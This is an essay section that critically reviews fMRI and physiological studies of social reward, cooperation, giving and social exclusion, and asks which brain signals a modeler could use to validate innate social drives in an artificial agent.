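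If the ventral striatum tracked how much the women valued cooperating, it should have responded in the loss version too. The orbitofrontal cortex looks like a better match for their feelings, but in the 2002 study it also responded to cooperation with a computer. A measure of social value should respond to cooperation with people whether or not it earns money, and respond less to cooperation with a computer, but neither region met both conditions.

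### Fair offers and gifts

Tabibnia, Satpute and Lieberman (2008), in *The Sunny Side of Fairness*, separated the effect of fairness from that of money in the ultimatum game by varying the total being split, so that an offer of $5 could be a share of either $10 or $23. In a scanning experiment with 12 people, fair offers made participants happier than unfair offers of the same value, and activated the ventral striatum and several other regions associated with reward.

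The amount of money can't explain that difference, but surprise might. If responders expect about 43% of the total, as participants in another ultimatum game study did, then $5 out of $10 is a little better than expected and $5 out of $23 is much worse. The contrast also doesn't show whether the fair offer was pleasant or the unfair one was disappointing, because an agent that disliked unfairness but took no pleasure in fairness could produce it too.

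Studies of charitable giving can remove the participant's own earnings altogether. Kuss, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *A reward prediction error for charitable donations reveals outcome orientation of donators*, asked 33 people to make choices that affected their own payoffs and payoffs to a charity. The experimenters then discarded some of the chosen outcomes, so that participants or the charity got more or less than expected. Activity in the nucleus accumbens followed this prediction error for participants' own money and, among people willing to donate, activity at the same location also followed it for the charity's money.

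This is better evidence of social value than the cooperation studies provide. Surprise was part of the response, but a donor can be pleasantly surprised by a charity's gain only if she cares whether the charity gets the money. The main alternative explanation is that donors were annoyed when the experimenters overruled their choices.

In *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give*, Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn (2019) combined 36 studies with 1,150 participants. They called giving "altruistic" if it could bring no external benefit, as when people donate to charity or pay to reduce someone else's electric shocks (21 studies, 557 people), and "strategic" if it might, as in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma (15 studies, 593 people). The analysis covered the moment of decision, before participants learned how anyone had responded, so surprise at a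 partner's choice could not have affected the results.

Both kinds of giving produced more activity than selfish choices in the left nucleus accumbens, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the right orbitofrontal cortex and the subgenual anterior cingulate, which is below the front bend of the corpus callosum. In the altruistic tasks, participants gave away money with no prospect of getting it back, so something about giving must have been worth the cost to them. It might have been the recipient's welfare, relief from distress, a sense of having followed a moral rule, or the hope of impressing the experimenter. The meta-analysis can't separate these motives, which would require different circuits in an agent.

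The two kinds of giving also differed:

| | More active in altruistic giving | More active in strategic giving |
|---|---|---|
| **Striatum** | – | Right nucleus accumbens, left caudate |
| **Cingulate** | Subgenual anterior cingulate | – |
| **Ventromedial prefrontal cortex** | Back part | Front part |

Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn suggest that the nucleus accumbens may add the satisfaction of giving to the expected payoff, or may respond more strongly to external rewards than to that satisfaction. But strategic tasks also involve more uncertainty and more thinking about what a partner will do. The clusters were also small, at 13 voxels in the right accumbens and 15 in the subgenual cingulate. The analysis included only 21 of the 35 altruistic studies and 15 of the 45 strategic studies the researchers had identified, mostly because other teams did not supply usable data.

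### The common-currency dispute

People can choose between earning more money and keeping a friend's good opinion, so the brain must have some way to compare the two. According to the *common currency* hypothesis, the brain represents the value of both on a single scale, using the same regions and perhaps the same neurons. Other researchers think partly separate circuits represent social rewards. Both views could be right if separate circuits first evaluate each kind of reward and another region then compares them on a single scale.

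Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, tested the common-currency hypothesis by giving the same 19 people monetary and social rewards. In one task participants gambled for money, and in the other they saw flattering descriptions that strangers had supposedly chosen for them. The two rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum.

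As with felt and observed pain, the overlap could come from separate groups of neurons, so Wake and Izuma (2017) reanalyzed the data to compare patterns of activity across voxels. They found that money and a good reputation produced similar patterns in the left caudate and in the nucleus accumbens on both sides. They concluded that the same neurons process both rewards. The scans can't establish this, because two intermingled groups of neurons could be distributed similarly across voxels. Still, similar patterns are harder to explain with separate circuits than simple overlap is.

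Larger analyses have found similar results for the anticipation of rewards. In the *social incentive delay task*, participants see a cue that means a fast response will earn them a social reward, usually a picture of a smiling face. Gu and colleagues (2019) compared studies of social reward anticipation (about 700 participants) with studies of monetary reward anticipation (about 2,000). Both kinds of anticipation activated the ventral striatum, the anterior insula, the supplementary motor area and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons.

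These results support a common response to anticipated rewards, but not necessarily to pleasure. Martins and colleagues (2021) found that a similar network, including parts of the striatum, was active when people anticipated a chance to avoid a social punishment, so the shared activity may reflect preparing to respond when something is at stake. *Shedding Light on Social Reward Circuitry* (Grimm, Balsters and Zerbi, 2021) reviews evidence that the outer surface of the anterior cingulate responds to information about other people's rewards, which suggests that some social coding happens outside the ventral striatum.

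This evidence best fits a common reward signal in the striatum, with some separate processing outside it. If the striatum puts all rewards on one scale, its activity can't show much about where a reward came from. A modeler could therefore use the signal to check how a simulated agent compares money with approval, but not to find out why it values approval.

A drug that changed the striatal response to social rewards but not the response to money could help separate the two. Oxytocin, a hormone that affects social bonding in many animals, once seemed a promising candidate. *Intranasal oxytocin modulates neural functional connectivity during human social interaction* (Rilling, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed an experiment in which 304 people received oxytocin, a related hormone or a placebo before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Oxytocin did not significantly change the overall response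 to mutual cooperation in the brain network studied. It reduced activity in the right nucleus accumbens in women and had no effect on any single region in men.

Other oxytocin studies don't resolve the matter. Kraus, Výborová and Silani (2023), in *The effect of intranasal oxytocin on social reward processing in humans*, reviewed 19 experiments and concluded that the hormone mostly affects how people respond to a social reward once they get it. But they acknowledge that results in humans are mixed and that recent studies with adequate samples found no effect or a negative one. Until an effect replicates, researchers can't use oxytocin to determine whether the striatal response to cooperation is social.

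### A brain signature for reward

A signature that combines activity across the brain might do better than one region. Speer and colleagues (2023), in *A multivariate brain signature for reward*, trained the Brain Reward Signature to predict how much money people won or lost. Their 39 participants did a monetary incentive delay task, in which a fast response to a target can earn money or prevent a loss. Here is how accurately the signature distinguished rewards from losses:

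| Test | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Original task** | 39 | 92% |
| **Another version of the task** | 12 | 92% |
| **Gambling task** | 1,084 | 73% |

The signature therefore works on new people and, less well, on a different way of winning money. It also passed an early test of specificity. In a similar task with disgusting outcomes, its score separated good feedback from bad but did not change with how disgusting the outcome was.

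The evidence on social rewards is much less encouraging. When people simply looked at faces, both positive and negative expressions raised the score. Speer and colleagues suggest that the signature may respond to information that people want, since people are often curious about unpleasant things. If so, a high score would not show that someone enjoyed what they saw. A stranger's smile is also a weaker social reward than a friend's approval, so this may not have been a fair test of the signature.

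Before using the signature as an internal validation target for cooperation, researchers would have to show that, with earnings held constant, it responds to social outcomes people like and not to those they dislike. Even then, a signature trained on money would miss any part of a social reward that the brain represents differently from winning money, and that may be the part a modeler most wants to copy.

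### What striatal activity can show

In *Neuromarketing* (2010), Ariely and Berns used the BrainMap database to estimate how strongly activity in the nucleus accumbens indicates reward. They calculated that activity there raises the probability of a reward process from a prior of 0.5 to 0.90. That implies a selectivity ratio of 9, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area and language. Inferring reward from accumbens activity is therefore one of the better reverse inferences, although with a prior of 0.1 the same ratio gives a posterior of only 0.5.

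But in a paid game, this inference adds very little. Grace earned $2, so it was almost certain before the scan that she had received some kind of reward. A modeler needs to know whether she also found cooperating rewarding. Suppose, for illustration, that money alone would activate the region 80% of the time, and money together with social value 85% of the time. Activity in the region would then favor the explanation that includes social value by a factor of only 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06. A region can therefore be highly selective for reward and still be nearly useless for distinguishing one reward from another.

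The caudate and putamen, parts of the striatum, help control movement and learning from feedback, so activity there during cooperation doesn't by itself show that cooperation is rewarding. Researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. Krill and Platek (2012), in *Working Together May Be Better*, found activity in the left caudate and putamen when people worked together to complete a maze, and concluded that cooperation is "inherently rewarding." But steering through a maze with a partner makes different demands on movement and learning than doing it alone, which could also explain the activity.

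The word "reward" is also ambiguous. Grimm and colleagues distinguish "wanting," the motivation to pursue something, from "liking," the pleasure of getting it. Dopamine is involved mainly in wanting, and people can want things they don't much like. An artificial agent could have separate variables for wanting, liking and reward prediction error, so a modeler who matched striatal activity to "reward" would still have to specify which one they meant.

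Even if researchers could soundly infer reward from brain activity, they still wouldn't know that the reward was *social*. Grace might have enjoyed being right about Hugo, or taking a risk that paid off. Researchers could make these explanations less likely by using single rounds with partners whose choices the participants had predicted, and by varying the partner's earnings while keeping the participant's fixed. If activity rose with the earnings of a partner the participant liked and fell with those of one she disliked, money and general surprise wouldn't explain it well. The weaker evidence on disliked people's pain already suggests that reward reverses in this way.

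It also would not show that the reward was *innate*. Dopamine neurons come to respond to a light that predicts juice, although the genome doesn't specify that this light is valuable. Similarly, a lifetime of being praised, helped and paid for cooperating could give cooperation a learned value. Byrnes places the striatum in the Learning Subsystem, so we would expect to find such values there whether or not an innate social drive helped to create them. Money is the clearest example of a learned value, because nobody is born wanting banknotes, yet they activate the striatum as reliably as almost anything researchers have tried.

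## Responses to social exclusion

If people want approval as much as Byrnes supposes, being ignored should feel bad. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* found that exclusion in Cyberball worsened players' reports of their feelings and needs by more than 1.4 standard deviations on average, a very large effect in psychology. The brain imaging results are much less consistent, and researchers still disagree about which regions respond to exclusion and whether the response is related to pain.

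A modeler could build an agent that dislikes exclusion in at least two ways. The first agent would have a signal for damaged relationships that feeds into the same variable as damage to its body. The second would register exclusion only as less approval than it had learned to expect. Both might withdraw after being excluded in a game of Cyberball. Most of the imaging research has tested whether people work like the first agent.

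### The social-pain hypothesis

Young mammals that lose their caregivers usually die. *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003) suggested that the system that keeps them close to their caregivers "may have piggybacked onto the physical pain system." On this view, the dACC acts as an alarm for both bodily injury and threats to relationships. Eisenberger's later review, *The Neural Bases of Social Pain*, predicts from this hypothesis that people who are more sensitive to one kind of pain should be more sensitive to the other, and that anything that increases or relieves one should do the same to the other.

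Eisenberger and colleagues scanned 13 people three times, always in the same order. The t-statistic in this table is the average difference from the inclusion scan divided by its standard error, so a larger value means a clearer difference.

| Scan | What happened | dACC activity compared with inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Watching** | The other two played, and the participant believed a technical fault kept them from joining | Higher (t = 4.34) |
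| **Inclusion** | All three played | – |
| **Exclusion** | The participant got seven throws, then none for about 45 throws | Higher (t = 3.36) |

Participants who reported more distress about the exclusion had more dACC activity, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.75 at two locations. They had less activity in the right ventral prefrontal cortex, an area low in the frontal lobe (correlation −0.68). People with more activity in this area also had less dACC activity, so the researchers proposed that it dampens the dACC's response. The anterior insula was also more active during exclusion, but its activity was unrelated to distress.

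The watching scan fits this interpretation poorly. Nobody had rejected the participants yet, and they knew they wouldn't be playing, but the dACC difference was at least as clear as during exclusion. Eisenberger and colleagues thought the brain might respond to the mere appearance of exclusion. A more mundane explanation is that playing the game lowers dACC activity, so any condition without playing looks high by comparison. The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt after watching, because the question would have spoiled the cover story.

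A correlation of 0.88 is also hard to believe. In 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues used it as a leading example in a critique of social neuroscience. Searching the whole brain for voxels that correlate with a rating, then reporting the correlation in those voxels, tends to overstate it. Lieberman and two colleagues replied that this can inflate the size of a relationship without making it false. But 0.88 is also far above the noise ceiling of about 0.63 for a task contrast of average reliability.

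The fixed order is another weakness, since anything that changes over a session, such as boredom or fatigue, could look like an effect of exclusion. Exclusion came last so that participants wouldn't expect it during the other scans. It is hard to avoid both problems, and the 2026 experiment in *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* still ran inclusion first for everyone.

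### Four meta-analyses

Four teams have since pooled the imaging studies to test whether the reported locations of activity cluster more than expected by chance. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis of Functional Imaging Studies of Social Rejection* (Cacioppo, Frum and colleagues, 2013) analyzed Cyberball and memories of romantic rejection separately. *A meta-analysis of the anterior cingulate contribution to social pain* (Rotge, Lemogne and colleagues) included several kinds of social loss. Vijayakumar, Cheng and Pfeifer (2017) analyzed a range of exclusion tasks and then Cyberball alone. The largest Cyberball analysis is *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network* (Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng, 2021).

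| Meta-analysis | Studies and participants | Tasks | Reliable dACC activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo and colleagues | 244 people in the Cyberball analysis | Cyberball; reliving a romantic rejection | No |
| Rotge and colleagues | 46 articles, 940 people | Exclusion, rejection, loss and negative evaluation, but mostly Cyberball | Yes, and ventral cingulate activity too |
| **Vijayakumar and colleagues** | 29 Cyberball studies, within a larger set | Several exclusion tasks; Cyberball alone | No |
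| Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng | 53 studies, 1,817 people | Cyberball | No |

The disagreement comes partly from which brain regions the researchers analyzed. Rotge and colleagues analyzed only the anterior cingulate, so they could show which parts of it respond to social pain but not how it compares with the rest of the brain. The other teams searched the whole brain. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng also left out studies without a whole-brain analysis, because some researchers had looked for activity only in the dorsal anterior cingulate (dACC), where they expected to find it. Excluding these studies removes a bias toward the dACC but could also hide a small effect, because a whole-brain search needs a stricter statistical threshold than a test of one region.

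The choice of task also affects the results. Rotge and colleagues found less dACC activity in Cyberball than in other tasks, so including the other tasks makes a positive result more likely. But stronger rejection doesn't fully explain the differences in results, because Cacioppo and colleagues found no general activation of the pain network even when people relived a rejection by a romantic partner.

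Researchers also differ in what they call the dACC and where they draw its borders. Rotge and colleagues, for example, call it the anterior midcingulate. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng checked the reported coordinates against a standard brain atlas. Fourteen of the 53 studies had reported dACC activity, but six of these had no peak inside the atlas's dACC. Another four studies had a peak inside it but used a different name, such as medial prefrontal cortex. By this count, 12 studies, or about 23%, had a peak in the dACC. The abstract gives a figure of fewer than 15%, which seems to leave out the four studies that used other names. By either count, most Cyberball studies found no peak there.

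In *Meta-analytic evidence for the role of the anterior cingulate cortex* (Eisenberger, 2015), an editorial about the work by Rotge and colleagues, Eisenberger defended the dACC's role in responses to exclusion. She agreed that Cyberball is a mild form of rejection, because strangers do the excluding. Some participants don't believe the game is real, some don't care, and some quickly calm themselves down. She argued that if the dACC reflects feeling hurt, researchers shouldn't expect activity there when participants didn't feel hurt, so they need to measure participants' feelings.

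This is a fair point, and Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng later tested a version of it. They analyzed 20 studies, with 632 people, in which participants had reported significantly more distress after exclusion, and still found no reliable dACC activity. The test isn't decisive, because it used average distress and didn't examine whether the most distressed people had the most dACC activity. But studies that correlated the two have had inconsistent results, and Rotge and colleagues found that distress was more closely related to activity in the lower and front parts of the anterior cingulate.

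Cyberball designs also vary. Some researchers run one long round of inclusion and then one of exclusion, while others alternate short blocks of each. Rotge and colleagues linked longer exclusion to activity higher in the cingulate and shorter exclusion to activity in the lower, or ventral, part. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng found reliable ventral cingulate activity with alternating blocks but not in the traditional design. Eisenberger suggests that people may stop believing the other players are real when exclusion repeatedly stops and starts. Longer inclusion might also build a stronger expectation of getting the ball. A modeler who uses the cingulate response to exclusion as a target could therefore need to target a different part of the cingulate depending on the length of the game.

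### Exclusion and inactivity

Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng found reliable activity in the ventral anterior cingulate, the posterior cingulate, parts of the frontal lobe, the back of the right insula and a visual area. Several of these regions belong to the *default network*, which tends to be active when people remember events, think about themselves or wonder what others are thinking. The researchers suggest that excluded players ask themselves why the others are leaving them out.

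That sounds plausible, but the default network also becomes less active when people concentrate on a task. In the inclusion condition, participants have to catch the ball and choose whom to throw it to, while during exclusion they mostly watch. Comparing exclusion with inclusion could therefore show more default network activity even if nobody minded being left out. The reverse inference from Neurosynth doesn't help much either. Of all the terms that Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng compared with their map, "social" matched best, with a correlation of only 0.18.

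In *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, Labek and Viviani (2024) tested this possibility in 26 people by comparing exclusion with both watching and playing. They used arterial spin labeling, a type of MRI that magnetically tags blood on its way to the brain and measures blood flow directly. This method is better than the BOLD signal for measuring states that last minutes.

Compared with playing, exclusion increased blood flow in the ventral anterior cingulate and the inferior frontal gyrus, which is low on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Both results agree with the earlier meta-analyses. The dACC showed no effect, even at a lenient threshold. But much of the same network was also more active when participants only watched, at the start, than when they played. *Neural signatures of bullying experience and social rejection in teenagers* reports a similar problem. Passive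 viewing already differed from inclusion, so exclusion differed less from passive viewing than from inclusion, the usual comparison.

In both regions, exclusion still produced slightly more blood flow than watching, so inactivity doesn't explain the whole effect. But the evidence for the remaining difference is weak, because it was significant only when Labek and Viviani limited the search to the two regions (p = 0.031 and 0.027), and because watching always came first, when the game was new. The remaining difference might reflect hurt feelings, an effort to make sense of the other players' behavior, or preparation for a throw that never comes.

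The anterior insula is no more dependable. In *Increased anger and stress and heightened connectivity between IFG and vmPFC*, exclusion increased insula activity. But *Here Comes Revenge* found more activity in an area including the insula and striatum when people got the ball during inclusion than when they didn't get it during exclusion. Getting the ball requires a decision and a button press, so the choice of comparison may have reversed the result.

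### Exclusion and surprise

Most people expect strangers to share the ball roughly equally, so exclusion is surprising as well as unpleasant. Somerville, Heatherton and Kelley (2006) separated the two by asking participants to predict whether other people would like them and then showing them the supposed verdicts. The dACC responded to verdicts that participants hadn't expected, which suggests that it tracks surprise. The ventral cingulate responded differently to acceptance and rejection.

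Bolling and colleagues (2011) found the opposite when they compared exclusion in Cyberball with a similar game in which one player kept breaking a rule about whom to throw to. Both the dACC and the ventral cingulate responded more to exclusion than to rule-breaking. But rule-breaking may be less surprising than exclusion, and it probably matters less to the participant.

Over-inclusion is a better comparison for exclusion. In *Is dorsal anterior cingulate cortex activation in response to social exclusion due to expectancy violation?*, Kawamoto, Onoda and colleagues (2012) had 22 students play short blocks in which they received 50%, 20% or 80% of the throws. The 20% and 80% conditions were equally far from an even split, and the students noticed the imbalance, later estimating their shares at 29% and 71%. They felt slightly more surprised by over-inclusion than by exclusion (4.4 against 3.8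 on a nine-point scale), but only exclusion raised their ratings of social pain.

The researchers compared runs of more than three throws that left the participant out (exclusion) with runs of more than three throws to the participant (over-inclusion), after subtracting the response to ordinary misses and catches. The dACC was more active during exclusion. If it had been responding only to the size of the surprise, over-inclusion should have produced at least as much activity.

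This is the best evidence in the dACC's favor, but it has two weaknesses. First, Kawamoto and colleagues accepted any cluster of more than 10 voxels in which each voxel had p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of voxels in the brain. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) later found that a similar rule produced false clusters in more than half of their analyses of data with no real effect. Second, dACC activity didn't correlate with social pain, while activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex correlated negatively with it. These correlations support the 2003 finding about the regulation of social pain better than the finding about the dACC's role in producing it.

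Over-inclusion also can't distinguish hurt from ordinary disappointment. Suppose each throw is a small reward. Getting 20% when you expected 50% is worse than expected, while getting 80% is better, so a signed reward prediction error would differ between the conditions even in an agent that didn't care about people. Here is what three possible signals predict:

| | Unexpectedly left out | Unexpectedly over-included | Left out, as expected |
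|---|---|---|---|
| **Surprise** | High | High | Low |
| **Disappointment about the ball** | High | Low | Low |
| **Social hurt** | High | Low | High |

The last column would separate disappointment from hurt, as long as the person still minded exclusion when they expected it. The scan in the 2003 experiment in which participants only watched doesn't separate the two, because participants blamed a technical fault rather than the other players.

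It would also help to track responses as exclusion builds up. *Feeling left out or just surprised?*, an experiment with 69 adolescents aged 11 to 17, included an over-inclusion condition and tested how brain activity changed with the running total of exclusion and inclusion events. A modeler could use this approach to compare an agent with people throw by throw. Surprise should fade as a player learns that the ball isn't coming, while distress might keep growing.

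### Two conclusions from the same scans

A breakup is a much stronger rejection than being left out of a ball game, so Kross and colleagues (2011) scanned 40 people who had gone through an unwanted breakup in the previous six months, as Florida Tech's *Rejection Hurts* describes. Participants looked at a photo of their ex-partner and thought about the rejection, or looked at a photo of a friend. In other trials, they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the arm.

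Rejection and heat both activated the dACC and anterior insula, as well as two areas linked to the sensory side of pain, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the upper back part of the insula. Kross and colleagues compared these locations with a database of more than 500 studies and found that activity there predicted physical pain with a probability of up to 88%. In the Institute for Social Research's *Study illuminates the 'pain' of social rejection*, Kross said that rejection and physical pain might be even more similar than researchers had thought.

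The 88% figure supports this conclusion less than it seems to because, like any posterior probability, it depends on the mix of studies in the database. Also, if looking at an ex-partner's photo activates these areas, then they can be active without bodily pain. The scans alone can't show whether this happens because rejection is like pain or because the areas are less specific to pain than the database suggested.

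Three years later, *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) reached a different conclusion from largely the same data. Kross and Tor Wager worked on both papers, and Wager led the laboratory side of both projects as senior author. Discover's *Social Pain, Physical Pain* (2014) described the new paper as more or less a reanalysis. The new paper covered 60 people, including the original 40. Participants had rated the heat and the ex-partner's photo as about equally unpleasant.

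Woo and colleagues trained one pattern to recognize heat pain and another to recognize rejection, then tested them on people left out of the training:

| | Pain pattern | Rejection pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Painful heat vs. warmth** | 92% | 59% |
| **Ex-partner vs. friend** | 59% | 80% |
| **Painful heat vs. ex-partner** | 100% | 88% |

Both 59% results were compatible with guessing. The two sets of weights were also almost uncorrelated across the brain (−0.04). The pain pattern relied on areas that receive signals from the body, while the rejection pattern relied more on areas used to think about other people's minds.

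Woo and colleagues deliberately chose a training method that favored finding patterns specific to pain or to rejection. They trained the pain pattern to separate painful heat from all the other conditions, including the ex-partner's photo, and the rejection pattern to separate the ex-partner's photo from all the others, including painful heat. The algorithm would have given little weight to any location that responded equally to both, because it would have been little use for telling them apart. A fairer test of sharing compared each person's map of heat minus warmth with their map of ex-partner minus friend. These maps were uncorrelated in the dACC, the anterior insula and both areas that Kross and colleagues had highlighted.

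The reanalysis substantially weakens the case for shared pain because it used mostly the same scans that had shown the overlap. It doesn't rule out a small shared component, since the 59% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 72% and fMRI patterns could miss a shared group of neurons. The earlier test of the Neurologic Pain Signature on people looking at their ex-partners also used the same 40 people, so the evidence is less independent than it looks.

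The rejection pattern may not be specific to rejection either. When participants described their feelings while looking at their ex-partner's photo, 40% of their negative emotion words were about sadness, 23% about anger and only 10% about pain. The pattern might respond just as strongly to a photo of someone who had died. It might also fail to respond to Cyberball, where there is no lost relationship to remember. A modeler would need to test both possibilities before using the pattern to validate an exclusion drive.

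### Painkillers

If physical and social pain share a mechanism, a drug that relieves one should relieve the other. DeWall and colleagues (2010) tested this with acetaminophen (paracetamol). In their first experiment, 62 people took the drug or a placebo daily for three weeks and rated their hurt feelings each evening. The ratings fell over time in the acetaminophen group but not in the placebo group.

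In the second experiment, 25 people took acetaminophen or a placebo for three weeks and then played Cyberball in a scanner. During exclusion, the drug group had less activity in the dACC and anterior insula but reported as much distress as the placebo group. If activity in these regions produces the distress, reducing it should have reduced the distress. A sample of 25 could easily have missed a modest difference in distress, but it could also have produced a misleading difference in brain activity. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng list this experiment among those that examined the dACC as a region of interest without a whole-brain analysis.

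Later trials haven't simply replicated the earlier finding. Vangelisti and colleagues (2014) found that ibuprofen reduced hurt feelings after exclusion in women but increased them in men. In a 20-day trial with 42 people, Slavich and colleagues (2019) found that acetaminophen had a benefit that depended on how forgiving participants were. Effects that appear only in one sex or one type of person are common in small studies and often disappear in larger ones.

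Even if acetaminophen reliably reduces social hurt, it might not do so through a system shared with physical pain. Durso, Luttrell and Way (2015) found that the drug made unpleasant pictures seem less unpleasant and pleasant pictures less pleasant. A drug that dulls feelings in general would reduce social hurt even if social and physical pain had nothing in common. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the drug also reduces the pleasure of being over-included.

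### Heart rate, pupils and scalp electrodes

Bodily measures are cheaper than brain scans, and researchers can use them with more people. *Neuroimaging studies of pediatric social anxiety* cites an experiment in which young people's pupils widened when peers left them out of an online chat. Anger, surprise or the effort of following the conversation could also have caused this. Researchers have also measured stress hormones during Cyberball, with mixed results.

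Scalp recordings have a similar problem. Exclusion changes a brain wave called the P3, which appears about a third of a second after an event and is larger when the event is rare. *Target and Non-Target Processing during Oddball and Cyberball* compared the game with a task in which people watch a screen for an occasional target. Making the target rarer changed the P3 in much the same way as excluding the participant did. Most of this signal therefore seems to track how often the ball arrives, so an agent could reproduce it by counting throws.

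Heart rate is a more promising measure. Gunther Moor and colleagues (2010) showed people photos of strangers, asked them to guess whether each stranger would like them, and then revealed the supposed answer. Participants' heart rate slowed briefly after the answer, and it took considerably longer to return to normal when the answer was an unexpected rejection. Surprise alone can't explain this, because unexpected acceptance didn't have the same effect. Later experiments with similar tasks found strong cardiac slowing after unexpected rejection.

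But in these experiments, an unexpected rejection was also a disappointing result in a guessing game, and nobody lost their place in a group. To test whether the heart responds specifically to social rejection, researchers could compare its response to rejection with its response to an equally unexpected and unpleasant loss of money.

### Choosing a target for an exclusion drive

Behavior and self-reports rule out some simple circuits. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion* reports that people feel excluded even by computer players and by people they dislike. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* adds that telling participants they are playing with a computer doesn't change the effect. An agent whose exclusion drive switched on only for real people, or only for friends, wouldn't match these findings. Byrnes could reply that cartoon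 players are enough to trigger his "thinking of a conspecific" flag, as a moving face on a screen might be, but then the agent would need that detail built in. His friend/enemy setting is harder to reconcile with the distress people feel when they are left out by people they despise.

None of the internal signals is ready to be a target for the drive behind these reactions. The well-known dACC response is the worst choice, because most Cyberball studies don't find it and the dACC can also respond when nobody has excluded the participant. The ventral cingulate response is more repeatable, but a modeler should use exclusion minus *watching*, since an agent could match exclusion minus inclusion just by tracking whether it is busy. That narrower contrast must be measured in a much larger study, with the order of conditions varied between participants. Cyberball also lasts only minutes, so it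 may reveal little about the need for company that builds up during prolonged isolation.

The rejection pattern and the delayed recovery of heart rate are better candidates for further work. The pattern can already distinguish rejection from physical pain, and the heart response can distinguish a bad surprise from a good one, but neither has yet been shown to be specific to exclusion. Until one is, a modeler would learn more by checking whether an agent reacts as people do to exclusion by strangers, computers and disliked players than by looking for a component that resembles the cingulate cortex.

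## Where innate social drives sit and what scanners can see

Studies of unfairness, others' pain, cooperation and exclusion mostly report activity in the insula, the cingulate cortex and the striatum. Byrnes assigns all three to the Learning Subsystem. The *location problem* is that the innate circuit a modeler wants to copy would instead be in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

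This matters more because researchers can currently scan the hypothalamus only to a limited extent, and activity in the cortex reveals only a little about what the innate circuit is doing.

### Byrnes's proposed locations

Byrnes guesses at the location of most parts of his circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*:

| Part | Proposed location | Innate or learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectors for faces, gait and voices** | Superior colliculus (sight) and inferior colliculus (sound), in the brainstem | Innate |
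| **"Thinking of a conspecific" flag** | A cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus | Innate |
| **Friend/enemy setting** | Two cell groups that inhibit each other, probably in the medial hypothalamus | Innate |
| **Predictor of arousal from what a person sees and hears** | Amygdala | Learned |
| **Predictor of arousal from how the body feels** | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | Learned |

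He isn't confident about the details. He placed the flag in the medial preoptic hypothalamus because its many small cell groups often have a role in social interactions, but he says he has no particular insight into the exact spot.

If Ana's landlord often shouts at her, the first predictor learns to raise her arousal whenever he appears, even if he is calm. The second has learned only from Ana's own bodily feelings, so when she looks at the landlord, its output depends on how agitated *he* seems. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by showing people someone they find threatening and someone they don't, each in a calm and an agitated state. If Byrnes is right, part of the amygdala should respond to the threatening person in either state, and part of the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex should respond to agitation in either person.

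That experiment would test only the learned parts. For the innate ones, Byrnes looks to animal research. He suggests finding a detector, such as the one for faces, tracing which cells it sends signals to, and studying those cells one group at a time. He also hopes for a *connectome*, a complete map of the connections between neurons. He thinks a mouse connectome is feasible within years and that, with enough funding, a monkey or even a human one could arrive before AGI. A connectome would show whether the right connections exist, but not when the cells are active, so researchers would still need recordings.

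### What cortical activity can reveal

A predictor learns to match an innate signal, so its activity should come to resemble that signal. Researchers might therefore learn something about the innate circuit by measuring activity in the cortex or striatum. But different innate signals can teach the brain the same response.

Suppose Irma and Jonas both find it unpleasant to see a friend in distress, and the response in each of their brains is −1. Irma has an innate circuit that penalizes her when she sees a friend in distress. Jonas has no such circuit, but he has learned to expect a loss because his friends have usually stopped helping him when they were in distress. A scan would show the same response in both.

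An experimenter could try to separate them by repeatedly showing them a friend in distress without any loss following. If Jonas's prediction moves halfway toward the actual outcome each time, the responses would be:

| | 1st time | 2nd time | 3rd time | 4th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irma (innate penalty)** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Jonas (learned expectation of loss)** | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

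In practice, the result would be harder to interpret. Irma might get used to the sight, and a few laboratory trials may barely change what Jonas has learned over a lifetime. He might also learn that distress is harmless in the laboratory but still expect a loss everywhere else. Modelers still need this kind of evidence, because one measurement of cortical activity can show that a person has come to care about something, and a change in that activity under new conditions can hint at why.

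### Small nuclei and large voxels

The hypothalamus is about the size of a pea and has more than ten *nuclei*, or clusters of cells, on each side. Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus*, scanned it at 7 tesla, a much stronger magnetic field than the 3 tesla of most research scanners. This let them use voxels 1.1 mm wide, and their outline of the hypothalamus contained 1,019 of them. With the 3 mm voxels of many ordinary scans, the same volume would contain:

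1,019 × 1.1³ / 3³ ≈ 50 voxels

That is about two voxels per nucleus, and most of them would straddle a border.

Smaller voxels don't solve the whole problem, because cells with opposite roles can be neighbors. Suppose a voxel contains both Byrnes's friend cells and his enemy cells. When Ana sees a friend, the friend cells contribute 10 units of signal and the enemy cells 2. When she sees an enemy, the friend cells contribute 2 and the enemy cells 10. The total is 12 both times, so the contrast between the two conditions is zero, even though the cells distinguish perfectly between friend and enemy.

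Pulsation is another problem because the two halves of the hypothalamus lie on either side of the third ventricle, a narrow space filled with fluid that moves with each heartbeat. Lee and colleagues removed the voxels whose signal varied most, which they assumed were in the ventricle. In a social task, the noise might not be random. If seeing an enemy makes the heart beat faster, the pulsation also changes, and that change could be mistaken for brain activity.

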